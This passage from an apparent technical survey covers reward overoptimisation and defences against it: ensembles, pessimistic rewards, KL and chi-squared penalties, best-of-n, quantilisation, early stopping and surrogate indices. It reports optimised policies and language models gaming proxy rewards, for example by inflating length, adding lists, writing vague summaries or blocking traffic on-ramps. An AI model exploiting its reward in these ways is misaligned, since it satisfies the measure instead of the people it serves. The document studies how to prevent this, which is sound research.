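Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues had, to test ensembles. The gold model had 7 billion parameters. They trained five proxy models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on the same labels with different seeds, and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. They also repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed at random, because human labellers often disagree.

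With best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward over the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. There was no overoptimisation when sampling used the ensemble's minimum reward or a variance penalty, but there was some when it used the mean reward and the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but removed it only when combined with a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for departing from the original language model. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward. The spread of scores helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, optimising the mean of the five reward models moved the language model towards responses on which they disagreed, and the variance between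 them grew about 2.5-fold. Under the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%.

In this experiment, the gold model both supplied the labels and served as the ground truth, so the labels could be wrong only at random. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data instead. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. With the resulting 25 reward models per size and task, they could compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

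The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summarisation and dialogue. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, which made their ensembles less useful. When the largest reward models were used to choose summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n sampling beat the original language model 90% of the time with the mean of a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged these comparisons, so the figures may be too favourable. The choice of scoring rule made little difference, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

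During reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training reward rose, most often with single models and least often with pretraining ensembles. Scores from a separate language model that had not seen the preference data showed more of these declines.

Eisenstein and colleagues then found faults that all the members rewarded, and the ensemble rewarded them too. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained lists. After the language model was trained against a pretraining ensemble, about half of its answers did. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post. When the reward was factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

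Preferred and rejected answers contained lists equally often, so people's choices gave no obvious reason to favour lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moved the responses far from the training data, where all the models extrapolated in the same wrong way. An ensemble's spread would then be least reliable far from the training data, where an uncertainty estimate is most useful.

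### How shared errors hide from an ensemble

The effect of shared errors follows from a short calculation. Suppose each of J models has an error of variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their mean then has variance

σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

while the average variance of their scores around that mean is

σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

With five models and σ² = 1, raising the correlation between their errors from 0 to 0.9 increases the variance of the mean's error from 0.20 to 0.92 but reduces the models' disagreement from 0.80 to 0.08. An uncertainty estimate based on disagreement would therefore fall even though the ensemble had become less accurate.

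Adding models does not solve the problem of correlated errors. If the correlation between models' errors is 0.5, five models reduce the error's variance as much as 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of models can do better than two independent ones. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) found that a panel of four real models was worth about 1.5 independent ones.

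They also prove that no analysis of the models' scores alone can reveal a shared error. Raising a response's latent utility and lowering every model's error on it by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged. Answer C could have a latent utility of 3.5 and no error, or a latent utility of 1.0 and a shared error of 2.5. As with the two hospitals with identical records, a more elaborate scoring rule can't solve the problem. The developer needs outside evidence or an assumption about how the errors arise.

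Afrin and Shihab tested six scoring rules with five models on maths problems, choosing among 32 answers from a small language model. On the 120 test problems, an evaluator that always recognised a correct answer would have succeeded about 37% of the time. Choosing by the mean score succeeded 10.0% of the time, by the minimum 10.8% and by the best single model 7.5%. No rule was clearly better or worse than the mean. Using all five models instead of one raised the success rate by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The language model solved only 3% of the problems per attempt, so these results may not apply where correct answers are common. They are consistent with the 2023 experiments, in which ensembles helped but left much of the error.

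### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A penalty based on distance could lower the score of answer C if C differs from the answers the language model usually gives, even if the reward models agree on C's score. The largest recent improvement comes from a method of this kind, which Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call caution in *From Curiosity to Caution*.

Yu and colleagues train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar responses, so the method subtracts a multiple of its squared error from the reward. In their experiments, they trained the network on answers to school maths problems from GSM8K, a standard test set, then applied it to new GSM8K problems and to two harder tests, MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the method chose the best of 512 responses.

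| Test | Reward model only | Reward model with penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the reward model's accuracy peaked at 79.3% for a smaller number of answers and then fell by almost eight points. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and fell by only 1.5 points, so it was still higher at the end than the reward model's peak without it.

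On the two harder tests, ignoring the reward model gave the best results. The penalty protected the language model from a very poor reward, but that reward added nothing useful to the combined score. In one GSM8K example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the final line that the instructions required. The penalty moved it to 996th place. Some of the gain may therefore come from recognising the expected format, which would help less on tasks where good answers take many forms.

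The size of the penalty is also not a calibrated estimate of error. Networks that reproduced the reward model's features more accurately gave slightly worse final results, probably because they were also accurate on unfamiliar responses. A developer would need some correct answers to test against to know which network to use or how heavily to weight its error.

Other work builds the caution into the reward model itself. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a reward model to be pessimistic and report that a language model can then be trained to maximise its reward without a penalty for departing from earlier behaviour. In their summarisation tests, the resulting policy moved far from the original data and still performed well. This is a strong claim, but the evidence comes from one summarisation dataset.

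Disagreement between reward models and distance from their training data can also give opposite warnings. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a language model, each held closer to its starting point than the last. The most restricted version gave responses closest to the reward models' training data, yet the three reward models disagreed about them most. Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that greater restriction during initial training makes later reward hacking worse. The evidence for this is weak, because three versions would fall in a perfect order by chance one time in six, and the measure of reward hacking varied by millions in one run. They also optimised the ensemble's mean reward without penalising disagreement, so the experiment did not test whether such a penalty works.

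### When the people who label disagree

A learned reward can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few judgements, or because people truly disagree. Researchers call uncertainty from lack of knowledge *epistemic*, and uncertainty that would remain with unlimited data *aleatoric*. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) treats disagreement between labellers as a sign of aleatoric uncertainty, but notes that labellers can also disagree because some are careless or the task is unclear.

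Pessimism should penalise the epistemic part of the uncertainty. Suppose 400 people rate a response, half giving it 4 and half giving it 2. The mean is 3.0, the standard deviation of the ratings is 1, and the standard error of the mean is 0.05. Everyone gives a second response 2.5. If the latent utility is the average benefit to users, the first response is almost certainly better. Subtracting one standard deviation from its mean would give 2.0 and reverse the choice, while subtracting one standard error would give 2.95. With only four ratings, the standard error would be 0.5, and a cautious developer would have reason to prefer the second response until more ratings arrived.

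A developer may still want to avoid responses that please half the users and harm the other half. That is a decision about what the latent utility should be, so it belongs in the definition of the reward. Putting it in an uncertainty penalty would hide it in a technical setting.

Reward models fitted to comparisons already partly reflect disagreement between people. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, a response that 90% of people prefer gets a reward 2.2 higher than its rival's, while one that 60% prefer gets a reward only 0.4 higher. Adding a penalty for disagreement would therefore count it twice. However, the training data must record how people split, not only which response the majority chose. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) keeps this information by using several people's judgements of each comparison.

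Not all researchers separate the two in this way. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward for both kinds of uncertainty, on the view that either makes it less trustworthy. This is reasonable if disagreement mainly reflects labelling mistakes, but otherwise it pushes the language model towards responses that nobody objects to. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) found that the two kinds complement each other for choosing what to label next.

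Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are difficult to measure separately. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) tests for aleatoric uncertainty by reversing some training labels and for epistemic uncertainty by presenting unfamiliar inputs, and reports that its estimate rises on the unfamiliar inputs. In a study of facial expressions, *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), ambiguous faces tended to get high aleatoric estimates and unfamiliar images high epistemic ones. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with disagreement between human labellers, but the epistemic estimate's correlation was still substantial, at 0.59. If epistemic estimates for reward models follow disagreement to a similar degree, a penalty meant to account for missing knowledge will also apply to responses that people disagree about.

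## Limiting how far the policy departs from known behaviour

A developer can restrict the policy instead of correcting the reward. People design a proxy with familiar behaviour in mind, or fit it to examples of that behaviour, so its scores are most trustworthy for that behaviour. In Laidlaw and colleagues' traffic simulation, the trained cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on an on-ramp, so a penalty for departing from human driving would have counted heavily against this strategy.

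Such a penalty needs a reference policy and a measure of distance from it. For a language model, the reference is usually the model before optimisation, and for a hospital it could be the doctors' current practice. The choice of distance measure determines which failures the penalty prevents.

### The KL penalty

Let P(y) be the probability that the reference policy gives response y, and Q(y) the probability under the new policy. The KL divergence is

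KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) · log( Q(y)/P(y) ).

If a new policy gives only responses from the reference policy's top 1%, in their original proportions, each has become 100 times as likely and the KL divergence is log 100 = 4.6 nats. Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly maximise

E_Q[R] − β · KL(Q‖P),

where β is the price of each nat. By the algebra that gave the Gibbs posterior, the best policy multiplies each P(y) by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Training only approximates this policy, because the exact calculation would require a sum over every possible response.

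If the proxy reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, raising its average by g requires a KL divergence from that policy of at least g²/2 nats. A gain of 1 therefore requires at least half a nat, and a gain of 10 at least 50. If the proxy is instead the sum of a standard normal utility and an independent standard normal error, the policy that maximises the average proxy within 4 nats raises average utility by 2.0, compared with 2.8 if the proxy had no error. Half of the divergence goes into raising the error, but average utility still rises with every extra nat.

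### When a huge error costs almost nothing

This result depends on the tails of the error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. The paper calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

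For example, suppose that the latent utility lies between 0 and 1 and that the error exceeds t with probability t^(−2), for any t above 1. The reference policy then gives a response with an error above one million once in 10¹² times. A new policy gives such responses one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence is

0.001 · log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 · log(0.999) = 0.02 nats.

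The average proxy reward rises by about 2,000, because errors above one million average two million. The average utility changes by at most 0.001. With a standard normal reward, a gain of even 1,000 would require a divergence of 500,000 nats, and a divergence of 0.02 nats would allow a gain of only 0.2.

A larger β does not solve the problem. In this example, β would have to exceed 100,000 for the penalty to outweigh the new policy's gain. But if one in a million of the policy's responses had an error above one billion, the gain would be the same and the KL divergence would be only about 0.00003 nats, so β would have to exceed 70 million. In general, a policy can gain about c by moving a probability of c/t to outcomes with errors above t. The KL divergence is then at most about c/t times the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the original probability of those outcomes. For a heavy-tailed error,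 this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero as t increases.

Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for the result that the proxy reward rises without limit while the utility stays at the level of the reference policy. The name may overstate the theorem, since the policy in the example is no worse than the one before training. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. A training run that samples a few million responses would almost certainly never produce one that occurs once in 10¹² samples, although it might reach similar responses through a series of smaller changes. Kwa and colleagues agree that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

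They are more pessimistic about capping the KL divergence at a fixed amount. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy gains more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its ordinary responses, so they expect those responses to get worse. They did not test this argument, which rests on a simple model with three adjustable quantities.

One remedy is to bound the reward. If the developer caps every score at 10, a policy that gives extreme responses one time in 1,000 raises its average score by at most about 0.01. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding the reward does harm when extreme rewards are real, as in stock trading, where an agent with bounded rewards would have no reason to consider very large gains or losses.

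### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 responses from a language model. The smaller model's scores on random text were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores on the language model's responses. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, because one plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

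Random sampling is likely to miss very rare responses. If a reward model greatly overrated one response in a million, a sample of 16,000 would miss it 98% of the time. Kwa and colleagues therefore also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one they found was so improbable that a language model would need more than 13 nats of divergence to produce it 1% of the time, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Selecting ordinary responses with high scores would have raised the average reward far more for the same divergence.

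These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed too, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible sequences, and both reward models are small by 2026 standards. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded, light-tailed utility, relaxing the KL penalty raises the average utility without limit. But the gold reward in Gao and colleagues' experiment eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment depended on the utility, so that the responses with the largest errors also tended to be bad.

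Dependence can prevent improvement even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility. Suppose that the utility is standard normal and that responses with a utility between −1 and 1 have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, while all other scores are exact. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from the noisy responses, so the average utility of the selected responses never rises much above 1, however strict the selection. (Kwa and colleagues give this example with a limit of 0, but the correct limit is 1. It still contradicts the unlimited improvement that independence would allow.)

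### Limits on how much more likely a response can become

The policy in the heavy-tailed example made some responses a billion times as likely as before. This barely raises the KL divergence, because the divergence averages the logarithm of the increase over all the policy's responses. Two simple procedures limit the increase for every response.

One way to limit the departure is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If no two responses have the same score, a single draw is equally likely to fall at any percentile u of the scores. The best of n has density n·u^(n−1), which never exceeds n, so no response becomes more than n times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives the formula that Gao and colleagues used for the KL divergence from the reference policy, log n − (n−1)/n. This formula is an upper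 limit, because the divergence is lower if the model often repeats itself and zero if it always gives the same answer.

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, selects at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's responses, as ranked by the proxy. Each of these responses becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the rest are never selected. So a harm that is never negative and averages C under the reference policy averages at most C/q after quantilisation. This bound holds even if the developer does not know what the harm is or how the proxy fails to measure it.

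With q = 1%, responses with errors above one million in the heavy-tailed example would still occur at most once in 10¹⁰ responses. The guarantee is weaker when the reference policy already causes harm fairly often. If it causes serious harm in one case in 1,000, the quantilised policy could cause it in one case in ten.

Best-of-100 sampling has nearly the same effect as quantilising at 1%. If the proxy is normally distributed and accurate, best-of-100 raises average utility by 2.51 standard deviations with a KL divergence of 3.6 nats from the base policy, and quantilising raises it by 2.67 with a divergence of 4.6 nats. Both methods can increase the probability of any response by at most a factor of 100.

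Neither method makes a bad proxy useful. With heavy-tailed error, very strict selection can still bring average utility back to the reference policy's level, as in the earlier examples without a penalty.

### How many samples to draw

In best-of-n sampling, the developer still has to choose n. Suppose that a response at percentile u of the proxy has a true reward of u − u⁹⁹. The true reward then rises with the proxy for most responses but collapses among the highest scores. It is 0.94 at the 95th percentile, 0.62 at the 99th and 0 at the top. The average under best-of-n is

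n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99).

| Samples drawn (n) | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 |

The best choice is n = 10. Drawing 99 responses is no better than drawing one, and drawing 1,000 is much worse.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds this peak from a sample of responses with both proxy and true rewards. It converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the n at which the average true reward stops rising. The developer needs true rewards only once, for calibration, and could get them from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. But that model is also a proxy, so errors in its scores can make the estimated peak wrong.

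HedgeTune relies on a theorem that the true reward has at most one peak or trough as n increases. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but that is too general. In the earlier example of rare scoring glitches, the average utility rises, falls and then rises again, and bounding the utilities would not change this. The theorem holds if the average true reward rises and then falls at most once as the proxy percentile increases, as in the table. Otherwise, the algorithm may settle on a lower peak or a trough.

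A developer can also keep n fixed and select less strictly. In soft best-of-n sampling, the probability of choosing a candidate is proportional to exp(λR), where R is its proxy reward. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and λ = 0 gives a random candidate. Khalaf and colleagues tested this with a proxy that was exact for most responses but ranked the top 5% in the wrong order. Once n reached about 50, the best λ gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n. In a second test, they used trained reward models and a gold reward model like those in the 2023 ensemble experiments. When the gold reward rose and then fell, tuning n or λ kept it at its peak. When the proxy was misleading from the start, the best λ was zero.

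Yu and colleagues' penalty lowers the scores of individual unfamiliar answers, while HedgeTune reduces selection by the same amount for all of them.

### When to stop training

Early stopping ends the optimisation before the proxy reaches its maximum. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward.

Suppose that training is currently moving the policy at an angle φ to the proxy's direction. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is a further θ away, so it makes an angle of φ + θ with the movement. The true reward can fall only if this exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as

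cos φ < sin θ.

The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is the proxy's steepest slope multiplied by cos φ. The developer can therefore track this rate and stop training when it drops below sin θ times the steepest slope. If the rate only decreases during training, this stopping point has the highest guaranteed true reward of any point on the path.

In the earlier example of the agent whose proxy swaps the values of two tasks, the angle between the two directions is 37 degrees, and sin θ is 0.6. At first the agent moves straight along the proxy's direction, so cos φ = 1. When its idle time runs out, cos φ falls to 0.32. The rule stops training at this point, where the true reward peaks.

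Because the rule stops at the same point for every true reward within 37 degrees of the proxy, it can stop too early. If the proxy had been exactly right, the agent would have stopped at a reward of 1.6 when it could have reached 2.0. In Karwowski and colleagues' artificial environments, the rule prevented every fall in the true reward, but it lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The losses were smaller when the proxy was close to the true reward.

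The rule also requires knowledge that developers may not have. To calculate the distance, they need to know how often the policy takes each action in each situation, and estimating these frequencies can be resource-intensive and noisy in large environments. The angle is even harder to estimate because it depends on the unobserved reward. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements or from the amount of data used to learn the proxy. Training stops sooner than necessary if the estimate is too large, and the result can be as bad as with no rule if it is too small.

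### The chi-squared penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues propose a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence,

χ² = E_P[ (Q/P − 1)² ],

where E_P is the average under the reference policy. Because it squares the increase in probability, rare exploits become expensive. The policy that produced errors above one million for 0.02 nats has a χ² of about one million.

The χ² divergence limits how much the average of any quantity W can change between the reference policy P and the new policy Q. The change is E_P[(Q/P − 1)·W], and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its size is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of W under P.

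To apply this to a proxy, rescale the proxy and the latent utility so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and let r be their correlation there. The difference between the proxy and r times the utility has variance 1 − r². Its average can therefore change by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), which gives Laidlaw and colleagues' bound:

true gain ≥ ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²) ) / r.

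With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the guaranteed true gain is 0.5 if χ² is 1. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the policy might be worse than the reference.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter bound. They separate the utility into r times the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy gain g is known, so only the remainder is uncertain, and g² of the divergence has already gone on raising the proxy. This gives

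true gain ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

In the same example, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at χ² = 1 and from −0.25 to −0.24 at χ² = 4. The two bounds always agree on whether a policy is guaranteed to be no worse than the reference. Both require

g ≥ √(1 − r²) · √χ².

This is the same stopping rule, with the correlation in place of the cosine of the angle and √χ² as the distance. If the correlation r is 0.8, the proxy must gain at least 0.6 for each unit of √χ².

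Both bounds require that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never did. They also require finite variances, and the error in the earlier heavy-tailed example does not have one. If that error exceeded t with probability t^(−3), its variance would be finite and the chi-squared bound would hold. The KL divergence would still be inadequate, because giving the extreme responses one time in 1,000 would raise it by only 0.03 nats.

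In tasks with many steps, penalising changes in actions can have a different effect from penalising changes in the situations they lead to. In Laidlaw and colleagues' blood-glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy in its actions, but over time it moved glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on actions alone cannot guarantee an improvement in general, so they apply theirs to the occupancy measure, which also reflects the situations the policy reaches. For a language model that gives a single response, the two penalties are equivalent.

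### How the penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on faulty proxies with each kind of penalty. The table shows the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, and the scales differ between tests.

| Test | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
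| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Every penalty in the table prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Penalising occupancy instead of actions brought the larger improvement, especially in the glucose test. The evidence for χ² over KL is weaker. The difference is small for the language model, and in the pandemic test the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on the situations reached. That result was still far from the −2.65 that training on the true reward achieved.

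These figures are also better than a developer could expect, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty's results at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Without access to that reward, a developer would have to guess the strength or estimate the correlation.

Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise their tighter bound in similar tests. These policies had competitive true rewards, and better worst-case rewards than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. The worst-case result is unsurprising, since the training maximised worst-case reward. The tests also showed a practical weakness in Laidlaw and colleagues' method, which estimates the divergence with a second network. When that network had too little training, the policy still reached situations that the reference policy never did. Training the network longer made this much rarer.

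Liu and colleagues chose r for each test by trying several values and keeping the one with the best worst-case reward. But r stands for the actual correlation between the proxy and the utility, so a developer who assumes too high a value gets a guarantee that may be false. The researchers acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose r when the correlation is unknown.

### When the limit blocks the best policy

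Limiting how far the policy departs from known behaviour also limits how much it can improve. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applies to the utility as well as the proxy, so a policy with a χ² divergence of 0.1 from the known behaviour cannot raise the average utility by more than 0.32 standard deviations, even if the proxy is perfect.

The limit can also rule out changes that would help. In the earlier hospital example, doctors treat half of their low-risk patients and one in ten of their high-risk ones. Under this practice, the proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the latent utility, so √(1 − r²) is 0.143. The table shows whether two policies meet the condition for a guarantee, with proxy gains measured in standard deviations.

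| Policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Gain needed for a guarantee | Change in latent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 5.0 | 0.23 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Treat low-risk patients only | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.11 | +0.03 |

The condition correctly rules out treating everyone, but it also rules out the best policy and every other change to the doctors' practice, because the proxy gain is never more than 0.136 per unit of √χ². A hospital that maximised either bound would therefore keep its current practice, with a latent value of 0.62, avoiding the fall to 0.60 but missing the rise to 0.65. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, at every correlation below 1, there are cases in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward but no policy has a positive guaranteed gain.

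Here the limit is too strict because utility varies much more between patients than between treatments. Even the small part of the utility that the 0.99 correlation leaves unexplained is large compared with the effect of treatment. Suppose the hospital replaces each score with the average for patients in the same risk group who received the same action. The correlation between these averages is only 0.60, but both quantities now vary much less. Maximising Liu and colleagues' bound then leads the hospital to treat all low-risk patients and about 31% of high-risk ones, which raises the latent value to about 0.635. To use this bound, the hospital would have to know the 0.60 correlation, which it cannot calculate from the proxy scores alone.

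## Using further evidence about the latent utility

To learn a figure like the 0.60 correlation in the last example, the hospital would have to collect other evidence, such as long-term outcomes for some patients or patients' own accounts of what matters to them. Using each kind of evidence requires an assumption that links it to the latent utility.

### Measuring the cost of a surrogate

Suppose a hospital has one set of records with thirty-day scores and another, perhaps from an older trial, with long-term outcomes. Xu and colleagues use such data to estimate how well a treatment rule learned from the surrogate, here the thirty-day score, would do on the long-term outcome. Surrogate regret is the average outcome lost by following the best rule for the surrogate instead of the best rule for the outcome. Surrogate gain compares the surrogate's rule with treating no one, and surrogate efficiency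 compares it with treating the same share of patients at random.

In the earlier example of a programme with room for half the patients, the best rule gained 1.0 per person, a random choice 0.75 and the proxy's rule 0.5. The surrogate regret is therefore 0.5, the gain 0.5 and the efficiency −0.25. The proxy looks useful if judged by the gain alone, but the hospital would do better by choosing patients at random.

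The two sets of records can cover different patients, provided that both come from the same population and meet the usual conditions of overlap and no unmeasured confounding. The analyst uses the surrogate records and half of the outcome records to estimate both rules and to predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment. For each patient in the other half, the estimated effect of treatment is

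predicted effect ± (actual outcome − predicted outcome) / propensity,

with a plus sign for treated patients and a minus sign for untreated ones. The analyst adds up these effects for the patients whom only the outcome's rule would treat, subtracts those for the patients whom only the surrogate's rule would treat, and divides by the number of patients. The result is the estimated surrogate regret. It is unreliable if many patients have effects close to the cut-off for treatment, because small errors then change which patients each rule selects.

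Xu and colleagues applied these measures to 25 million records from advertising experiments that withheld advertisements from a random subset of users. The outcome was a purchase, and the surrogates were a visit to the website and actual exposure to the advertisement. Targeting users by either surrogate beat random selection in every setting. Xu and colleagues describe the surrogate regret as small, at 49 to 195 purchases per million users, but the possible gains were small too. In one setting, where only 5% of users could be targeted, targeting by visits gained 421 purchases per million and had a regret of 195, so it missed about a third of the achievable gain. Across all settings, the share missed ranged from about 7% to 32%.

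### A valid surrogate and the wrong treatment

A surrogate can meet a strict statistical criterion and still lead to a poor rule. The best-known criterion, which Prentice proposed in 1989, requires that the treatment be unrelated to the outcome among patients with the same characteristics and surrogate value.

Suppose survival depends only on a blood marker. Patients with a marker of 0 have a 20% chance of survival, those with 5 have 80%, and those with 10 have 90%. Without treatment, everyone has a marker of 5. With treatment, it rises to 10 in 60% of patients and falls to 0 in the rest. Prentice's criterion holds exactly. Yet treatment raises the average marker from 5 to 6 while lowering survival from 80% to 62%, because the patients whose marker falls lose much more than the others gain.

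The hospital can avoid this mistake by scoring each patient on the survival the marker predicts instead of the marker itself. Athey and colleagues developed this idea into the surrogate index, a prediction of a delayed outcome from several short-term measures and the patient's characteristics. The analyst fits the prediction to older data with both the short-term measures and the final outcome, then compares predicted outcomes between the arms of a new experiment.

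*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the method. The new experiment must have no unmeasured confounding, and the short-term measures must together meet Prentice's criterion. The third assumption, comparability, is that a patient with given characteristics and short-term measures has the same expected outcome in both datasets.

Even if a treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measures, the index can be wrong. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, an unobserved factor may influence both the measures and the outcome, which can make the index overestimate long-term effects. Suppose each extra point of engagement makes a customer leave a service half a week sooner, because constant notifications are tiring. Customers who like the service are more engaged, and each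 point of liking keeps them two weeks longer. If liking raises engagement point for point and accounts for half of its variance, a regression on past data credits each point of engagement with

−0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 weeks.

The company would therefore send more notifications and lose customers sooner.

The index has nevertheless done well in some commercial tests. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies by their effect on revenue over 18 months. Policies that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice. After the first month, treatment effects estimated from the index were indistinguishable from those estimated from actual 18-month revenue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the benefit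 of running more, shorter experiments outweighs the loss of reliability.

Companies also use simpler versions. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026) describes the "autosurrogate", which estimates a treatment's long-run effect on a metric as its short-run effect on the same metric, sometimes multiplied by a conversion factor. A positive factor that is the same for all treatments can correct the size of the estimates but cannot change which treatment ranks first.

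### Learning what patients want

In the earlier example of a score that combined symptom relief with freedom from side effects, the analyst lacked only the patient's own weights.

*Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (Luckett, Laber and colleagues, 2021) estimates such weights from clinicians' past decisions. In the example, treatment is better for any patient who gives symptom relief more than 57% of the weight, so a clinician's decision to treat suggests a weight above that level. The method needs only observational records but assumes that clinicians approximately maximise each patient's utility. The paper illustrates the method with data from a study of bipolar depression.

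Zitovsky, Wilson and Kosorok (2023), in *A Flexible Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Into Q-Learning*, object that in many datasets the decisions were random, made by patients, or made badly by clinicians. A randomised trial is the best source for estimating a policy's value, but its random treatment assignments contain no information about preferences. If clinicians overrate a drug, the method would mistake their error for a preference for whatever the drug improves.

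Zitovsky and colleagues use questionnaires instead. They designed their method, latent utility Q-learning, partly for a trial of treatments for chronic low back pain. Patients in the trial answer 12 questions by choosing between two possible results, and they rank the outcomes by importance. They later rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7. The method assumes that each patient's utility is a weighted sum of pain, fatigue and cognition, with the patient's own unobserved weights. A statistical model estimates these weights from the answers. To calculate a treatment's expected utility, the method multiplies each expected weight by the corresponding expected outcome and adds the results. For patients who receive two treatments in sequence, it first finds the best second treatment for each possible history, then chooses the first treatment assuming that the best second one will follow.

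Maximising satisfaction directly would be simpler but can give the wrong answer. Suppose patients report being satisfied whenever their utility exceeds 0.5. One treatment gives everyone a utility of 0.55. Another gives 80% of patients 0.9 and the rest 0.45. Maximising satisfaction would choose the first treatment, because it satisfies everyone rather than 80%, even though the second has a much higher average utility of 0.81.

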